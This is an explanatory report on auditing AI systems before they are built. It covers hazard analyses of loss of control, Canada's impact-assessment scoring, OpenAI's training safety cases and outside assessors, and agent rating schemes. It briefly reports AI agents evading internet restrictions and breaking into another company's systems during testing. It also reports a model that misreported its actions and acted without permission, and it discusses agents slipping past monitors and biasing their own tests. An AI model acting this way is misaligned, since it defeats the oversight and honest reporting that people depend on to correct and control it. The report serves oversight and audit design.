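The phrase "loss of control" has no agreed meaning. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, collect definitions that range from a sudden escape by a powerful system to a slow growth in society's dependence on AI. Some writers treat losing control as a harm in itself, but more treat it as a dangerous state that may lead to harm. This choice determines whether a hazard analysis lists losing control as a loss or as a hazard. If it is a loss, the analysts have to look for what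 comes before it, even when nobody has been harmed yet.

Barrett and colleagues produced a set of prompts for people who run systems that contain AI. The prompts are questions for other analysts to use, and they cover each part of a simple control loop: the controller's decision rule and its picture of the situation, the process under control, the devices that carry out commands, the sensors and the delays. The paper demonstrates them on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. It does not audit any AI developer, and it leaves out some of the cases that worry people most, such as systems that have several agents or change their own training.

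Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) came closer to auditing a developer in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They examined a company that lets an AI agent write and run code on the company's internal systems. They consider control lost when people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

The company is imaginary. Carlucci and colleagues assembled it from the safety frameworks, risk reports and other documents that AI developers have published, together with laws and research papers. They assumed that it had reasonable safeguards, including restricted access, automated monitoring and human review of code. Then they applied three methods:

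| Method | What the analysts ask | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) | Does the written concept say who controls what, and with what information? | Powers and rules without a named owner |
| STPA | How could a control action be unsafe? | Correct commands that come too late |
| FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) | How could normal variation in everyday work add up to danger? | Safeguards that weaken although nobody breaks a rule |

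STECA is the closest of these to a pre-construction audit, because it needs only a written description of how the system is meant to work. On a first pass through the description, the analysts draw the control structure and record every gap in the description as a finding instead of guessing what belongs there. They also derive the requirements that the concept must meet to make sense. On the second pass, they compare those requirements with other evidence and mark each one as supported, violated or unknown. For each unknown, they request a specific piece of information.

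The first pass gave about 50 items. The published documents were fairly detailed about technical controls such as access and monitoring, and most of the questions there were about whether the numbers were adequate. For example, a monitor that takes 30 minutes to respond may be too slow for an agent that acts much faster. The documents had much less to say about who was in charge. Carlucci and colleagues found nobody named to carry out four actions:

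- keep the access policy up to date;
- assess catastrophic risks and write the quarterly summaries;
- pause, restrict or redirect the system;
- report incidents.

The documents also described four technical controls, such as the list of commands an agent may run, but didn't state who writes the rules each one enforces. Such a control can work as designed while its rules go out of date. The documents named someone who could expand the agent's deployment before an audit was complete, but nobody who could reduce it.

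The last of these is a gap any auditor could look for. The shop's gap log lists an owner for the daily cap on refunds, but no one with the authority to switch the agent off.

These findings do not prove that real developers lack these people. Carlucci and colleagues stress that a company may have an owner for each action without publishing the fact. Because the company in the analysis is imaginary, a mismatch between two documents also may not exist at any single real company. The findings are best read as questions to put to a developer. The two about catastrophic risk are the most pressing because, as the researchers note, they correspond to legal obligations.

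### Controls that work and still fail

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to examine what could go wrong with the command to shut an agent down. For example, the safety team may give the command after the agent has done the damage. The warning may have been waiting in a queue, or the team may have understood it at once but needed someone else's approval. No part has broken in either case. In a pre-construction audit, an emergency stop therefore needs a time limit as well as an owner. The hospital would have to decide how many minutes may pass between the first sign of a bad draft and the discharge agent stopping.

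Analysts using FRAM start by assuming that everything works more or less as planned. They list the main activities, trace how the result of each one affects the others, and ask what happens when several are barely acceptable at the same time. Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns of this kind.

The most familiar way for safeguards to weaken is gradual drift. A company grants an exception to a permission because a project is urgent, removes an alert that has never caught anything, and adds no reviewers as the number of code changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and weaken the safeguards in the same direction, so four checks that were planned to be independent may all end up missing the same problem.

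In a second pattern, the agent's behaviour changes abruptly when the company installs a new model, while the monitoring is still set up for the old one. A third pattern builds up as the agent writes code, tests and documentation and later reads them as a guide to what is normal. If the agent has a consistent bias, the bias ends up in the tests that are supposed to catch it.

The fourth concerns human review. The agent submits its code with an explanation, which the reviewer reads before or alongside the code. The reviewer then tends to check whether the code does what the explanation describes, and may not ask what else the code does. Carlucci and colleagues think this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

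The researchers hadn't observed any of these patterns in practice. FRAM is meant for studying how people really work, which requires watching them, but published documents describe only how a company intends to work. The method also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. The researchers dropped two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. Some of the candidate patterns and causes came from language models, and the researchers warn that this may have affected which ones they considered.

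Before a system is built, an auditor can't check whether its safeguards will drift, but the definition can include measurements that would reveal drift. Carlucci and colleagues suggest several, including the number and age of exceptions to the permissions, the time between an alert and a response, and how much work the agent produces compared with how much reviewers can handle. Some of these figures would help an attacker, so they propose that companies publish summaries and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence. The hospital could record how many drafts each clinician approves in a day and add another clinician when that number exceeds a set limit.

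Carlucci and colleagues also made a limited comparison of three hazard analyses, STECA, STPA and FRAM, on one system. The same small team carried out all three and concluded that each finds a different type of problem. They recommend starting with STECA, then using STPA and FRAM, although they ran the three in parallel. The team considered FMEA but did not try it, so the comparison doesn't show what a good FMEA team would have found. They add that other analysts with the same documents would probably draw a different control structure and list different hazards. They did not rank their findings, because that would require records of incidents and workloads that only the developers have.

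### When the analysis becomes an argument for safety

Organisations often collect the results of a hazard analysis in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Nimrod Review of 2009, which followed the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft in Afghanistan, drew lessons about how safety cases go wrong. Mylius draws on it to advise keeping an analysis "action-focused", so that its results directly inform decisions about the system rather than accumulate for their own sake.

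Mylius also describes a way to build the safety case from the results of STPA. For the discharge agent, one branch of the argument might run like this:

1. The agent is safe to use on this ward if the hospital prevents each of the losses on its list, such as an injury to a patient.
2. It prevents that loss if it prevents the hazards that lead to it, such as a patient leaving with conflicting instructions.
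3. It prevents that hazard if the coordinating program holds back the draft whenever the medicines lists conflict.
4. The program might fail to hold the draft because the family doctor's list is missing and it reads the blank as "no medicines".
5. In a test with a missing list, the patient record system blocked the draft.

A safety case begins with the conclusion its writers want to reach, which tempts them to collect whatever supports it. The fourth line counters this by requiring them to write down a way they could be wrong before they can offer any evidence. If the hospital later replaces its record system, someone can find the fifth line and repeat the test.

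However, the structure won't reveal a hazard that nobody listed. A reader who starts with the hospital's argument, like a code reviewer who starts with the agent's explanation, may confirm each line without noticing what is missing. An auditor could guard against this by writing their own list of losses and hazards from the system description before opening the safety case.

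## Required assessments and checklists: what happens when the audit becomes a rule

An auditor can write an independent list of hazards only if the project team allows it, and a team with a launch date may decide that it has no time for an audit. Governments and, more recently, an AI company have therefore tried requiring an assessment and holding up the work until someone accepts the result.

A rule that requires an assessment must specify who completes it, when it is due, who can refuse approval, and what the organisation must publish. A weak answer to any of these can make the rule useless. If the assessment is due a week before launch, refusing approval would mean scrapping a finished system. If nobody can refuse, the project can go ahead whatever the result. If the organisation publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it did the assessment.

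### Canada's questionnaire

*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that Canada has had such a rule since its directive on automated decision-making took effect in April 2019. The directive covers software that federal institutions use to make, or help make, decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. A program that ranks benefit claims therefore falls under it even if an official makes the final decision. The department has to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score puts the system at one of four levels, with more duties at higher levels.

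The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* instructs departments to complete the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, to check that the answers match what the team built. Departments publish the second set of results as the final ones, so an outsider can't see how the answers changed, or easily tell whether there was a first set.

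Canada's instruction to assess a system before building it is also weaker than its binding requirement to complete the same assessment before use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, requires the final results before production and excludes systems in test environments. The only duty it explicitly places at the concept stage is to consult the institution's lawyers. A busy team could therefore more easily neglect the early assessment.

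The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another senior official, is responsible for the assessment. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) records that the wording of this duty changed that year from "completing and releasing" the results to "completing, approving and publishing" them. Requiring approval is useful, but the official who gives it is the one whose programme would use the system. Only systems at the upper two levels need permission from anyone more senior.

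| Requirement, as of April 2024 | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision about a client | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The deputy head, who runs the department | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

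Guidance from the Government of Canada (2025) keeps the expert review at levels II to IV. Under the 2024 text, the department had to publish the review or a plain summary before production, or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. However, the department chooses its own reviewers.

### How the score works

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The questions about data are worth up to 55 of these points and those about impact up to 52. The rest cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing about the risks, such as consulting people, checking the data and giving clients a way to challenge a decision.

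The department may deduct 15% from its risk score only if it gets at least 80% of these 77 points, which means 62 or more. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

Suppose a department plans software that decides which benefit claims to refuse, and a fully informed team would give it 95 risk points. The figure is invented, but the example shows how much can depend on one answer.

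| Situation | Risk points | Mitigation points | Final score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the mitigation threshold | 95 | 61 | 95 | 56% | III |
| Just above it | 95 | 62 | 80.75 | 48% | II |
| Early in the design, with 15 risk points still unknown | 80 | 40 | 80 | 47% | II |

The first two rows differ by one mitigation point, which moves the system from Level III to Level II. At Level III, a person must make each final decision and the deputy head must approve the system, while at Level II the software may refuse claims by itself. A team on 61 points therefore has a strong incentive to find one more consultation to report.

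The third row follows from the Secretariat's rule that a team should choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know an answer. This is prudent for the mitigation questions, because a team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't describe, but on the risk questions it makes a project appear safer the less its team knows. A team at the start of design may not have chosen its data yet, and data is the area with the most points. The department in the example would begin at Level II, build software that decides alone, and learn from the second assessment that the directive forbids this.

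A more cautious rule would require the team to calculate two totals, one with the best plausible answers and one with the worst. This department would know from the start that its score lay between 80 and 95, and could design for Level III.

### What the questionnaire covers, and whether departments comply

The questionnaire is strongest on consequences, out of the five elements in a system's definition. Its 20 questions about impact cover rights, health, economic interests and the environment, including how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. It also covers authority unusually well. The department must state whether the project needs new policy or legal authority, and why. Robodebt's lawyers had answered that question before that scheme began. The questionnaire addresses scope through questions about the reasons for automation and the type of decision.

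The questionnaire is weaker on the other two elements, capability and constraints. It includes the system's capabilities, but the Secretariat designed it for software that informs or makes a decision. Its published outline doesn't mention what else a system's logins would let it do, so a department planning an agent would need a separate inventory of permissions. Most of the safeguards in the outline, such as audit trails and a recourse process, are worth having, but they help after a bad decision and don't prevent one.

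Kaye reports that several Canadian institutions have assessed their systems, including the employment and transport agencies, the veterans' department and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. This shows that some institutions apply the rule, but the compliance rate can't be calculated from a list of completed assessments because the list omits systems that went into use without one. With a complete public register of automated systems, anyone could check which ones lack an assessment.

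The directive doesn't require an unassessed system to stop operating. The Treasury Board can respond to non-compliance with any measure it considers appropriate, provided the Financial Administration Act allows it. The Secretariat's staff both oversee compliance and help departments fill in the form.

The team that runs the assessment calls it a work in progress, according to Kaye, and has revised its criteria, requirements and scoring several times. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, lists the timing of the assessments' release among the directive's challenges.

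### Australia's questions

Australia also has an AI impact assessment tool for government agencies, though its section on accountability is closer to a list of things to think about, which the Digital Transformation Agency sorts by phase. During design, agencies should consider whether the official responsible for a decision will be able to override the AI, for example because its output is based on biased data. Once the system is in use, they should consider what information that official needs to oversee it, and what records to keep of the official's reasoning when a decision requires judgement. They should also consider which reviews and tests to apply if the use changes.

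These questions work well together because an official who sees only the system's recommendation can make little use of a power to override it, and a team would notice that when answering the question about information. A team can also answer both questions from a design.

Unlike the Canadian directive, the accountability section has no score or deadline, and it doesn't name anyone who can refuse. Agencies "should consider" the points and can do so before building anything, but this part of the tool doesn't require them to. A conscientious Australian team might end up with a better early audit than a Canadian team that leaves everything until just before production, but a careless team would meet less resistance in Australia than in Canada.

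### Safety cases before a training run continues

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed for its own research that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The developer already has a base model by that stage, so the requirement would apply partway through construction, not before it.

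That is still earlier than usual for a safety case, which normally concerns whether a system is safe to deploy, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI had reason not to wait for deployment, because a check just before release would have come too late to prevent two incidents. Its models broke into another company's systems during testing in July. In September, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after an agent got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

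The journalist 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure in some detail:

1. The training team writes a case covering three things: how the training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors it.
2. Someone else writes a dissent that looks for holes in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
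4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it.
5. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

The second step is the most promising because it gives one person the job of arguing against the conclusion the training team wants. It will work better if that person's career doesn't depend on the run. OpenAI does propose to hold the senior leader of a run directly responsible for its safety case and to count safety in performance reviews.

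OpenAI's commitment was looser than the procedure suggests. The company called its guidelines initial and safety cases "an aspirational north star", and admitted that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude use of the model inside or outside the company. 卜淑情 reports that OpenAI was already applying the guidelines internally but expected to keep changing them.

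By November the language was firmer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to employee use, and another before public release. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now link to an approved safety case.

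A central service called Control Room could enforce this last rule. It gives each job an identity number, and the software that runs the models checks with it before producing any output. If Control Room fails, all requests are denied. When monitors decide to stop a job, its output ends within 35 seconds. Raj says that jobs are refused when someone has stopped them or when the service is down, but doesn't say whether a job with no safety case attached is refused, so an auditor should ask to see someone submit such a job.

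### Who judges the answers

The obvious objection to both checks is that people are assessing their own work. OpenAI's three vetoes belong to senior people at a company that needs new models to sell, and in Canada the official who wants the system approves its assessment. thezvi would add vetoes for the board and for members of the technical staff, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. OpenAI's November post mentions a board committee and an internal Safety Advisory Group, but only as bodies that may review or oversee the company's determinations.

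The one solid argument for self-assessment is that, before a system exists, the people planning it know far more about it than anyone else. An outsider who replaced them would mostly be asking them questions. It would be better for insiders to write the assessment and for outsiders to test its claims.

OpenAI began a version of this on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that will work with its staff: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, in a passage thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not assess.

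Such specific claims are much easier to test than "the run is safe", but the assessors can't publish everything they learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

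Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but considers that promise unmet. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the same complaint from Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group. She says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

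The restriction on conversations seems the most damaging, because assessors most need to hear from employees who think a safety case leaves something out, and those employees are the least likely to want their employer told first.

Laws can require outside assessment too. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, note that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act required an independent third party to assess certain "high-risk" systems. They add that most AI systems would not count as high-risk, which leaves most organisations to decide whether to seek an outside assessment.

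### An audit inside a drug company

The board of AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with more than 76,000 employees, published principles for the ethical use of data and AI in November 2020. In 2021 the company had an independent party audit how it was applying them. Mökander and Floridi observed the preparations and the audit over 12 months.

The company's business areas operate largely independently, so it let each one develop its own arrangements for AI as long as they fitted the principles. For the whole company, it produced an online playbook of regulations and good practice, and a document that stated the principles more concretely. It also set up an internal advice service and a board to review high-risk uses.

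Earlier research on such audits had concentrated on ways to measure and display what an algorithm does. Mökander and Floridi found that the company's main difficulties were ones managers would recognise from other reforms. It had to agree common standards across independent units, decide what the audit should include, communicate the changes and get people to adopt them, and work out how to measure whether anything had improved.

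Deciding what to include was hard because AstraZeneca's uses of AI could hurt people in different ways. The company used AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and prioritise reports of side effects. A poor suggestion for a new drug still has to get through years of trials, but if the software ranks a serious side effect too low, the report might wait while other patients take the medicine.

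This case involved one company, several years before most firms had agents to audit. The auditing Mökander and Floridi studied examines an organisation's past or present behaviour, so it differs from checking an unbuilt system. Measuring outcomes was one of the problems, so we can't tell from this case whether the audit made any system safer. The case suggests that a small organisation such as the housing association has some advantages, because the people who need to agree on a standard may all work in one office.

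### Ticking the boxes

Even AstraZeneca's more concrete statements were still fairly vague. Under fairness, one reads "We endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets". A manager can tick that for almost any project, and an auditor would struggle to prove the manager wrong. Once a form determines whether work may continue, people also learn which answers get approved and copy them from old projects into new ones.

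The best defence is to require evidence for each answer and judge the evidence separately. Canada partly does this by telling departments to have documentary evidence ready on request. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach, rating one released version of an AI agent from zero to seven stripes.

The assessment rates an agent from 0 to 3 on each of 40 capabilities, such as whether its runs must eventually stop, whether it needs approval for consequential actions, and whether it protects secrets. A separate grade records the strength of the evidence, which ranges from a statement in the documentation to an independent test. So a developer who writes "the agent stops after 50 steps" gets less credit than one who shows a run in which it did. An agent can earn one or two stripes from its documents and code, but somebody has to demonstrate the safety behaviours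 in actual runs for it to earn three or more.

Naik and colleagues tried this on 30 public agent projects, using only code and documentation. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 could not be given a level because the language models acting as judges had not seen the files they needed. Two stripes was the most any project could get without evidence from runs, so these results don't mean that the agents are badly made.

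A plan for an unbuilt system has no runs either, so it could earn at most two stripes out of seven. That seems about right for what an audit can establish before the system is built.

The method also handles missing information better than Canada's does, because a missing answer can't make the agent look safer. If the judges can't check a requirement, the result is "undetermined", with the range of levels that remain possible.

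The reliability of the ratings depended on which evidence the judges read. When they judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. When the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. This is a reason for a compulsory assessment to specify which documents a team must hand over, since a team that chose its own might get a different result without saying anything false.

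Naik and colleagues revised the AgentStripes rules after seeing the first results, and have not yet validated the levels or calibrated the settings. They work for a company, Algen.AI. The judges' agreement with each other doesn't show that human experts would agree with them.

Public evidence about commercial agents is also thin. Arora and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed agents. For 25 of them, the developers disclosed no internal safety evaluations, and 23 had no third-party testing. They caution that a company may test an agent without publishing that it did, but customers can't tell, nor can competitors deciding how much testing is normal. A publication rule such as Canada's would at least show which developers had tested their agents.

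### Delay

OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow the release of its models, and 卜淑情 expects longer training cycles and higher compliance costs. The delay could be proportionally worse for a small organisation. The housing association might wait weeks for an expert to review an agent whose worst likely mistake is sending a plumber to the wrong address.

Canada matches the requirements to the risk, so a Level I system needs no expert review or senior approval. This is sensible, but it makes the score more important, because a project that scores low when questions are left unanswered also avoids the checks that might have led to answers.

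Changes after launch cause further delay. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for an updated assessment after a significant modification, and possibly new legal advice and privacy and security documents. Departments can manage this for software that changes once a year, but a developer may want to change an agent's prompt every week. The team therefore needs to agree in advance which changes count as significant. Otherwise it will either reassess trivial edits or, more probably, treat no change as significant.

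Some delays show that a release check is working. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, the company's head of safety systems said that the model was not always honest about what it had done, and would push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. Nobody writing an audit before training could have predicted that this model would be worse than the previous one in these respects. OpenAI could still have written down beforehand how often a model may act without permission before the company cancels its release, which would make the decision easier to defend against colleagues who want to launch. OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model for later versions, so cancelling the release did not waste all of the earlier work.
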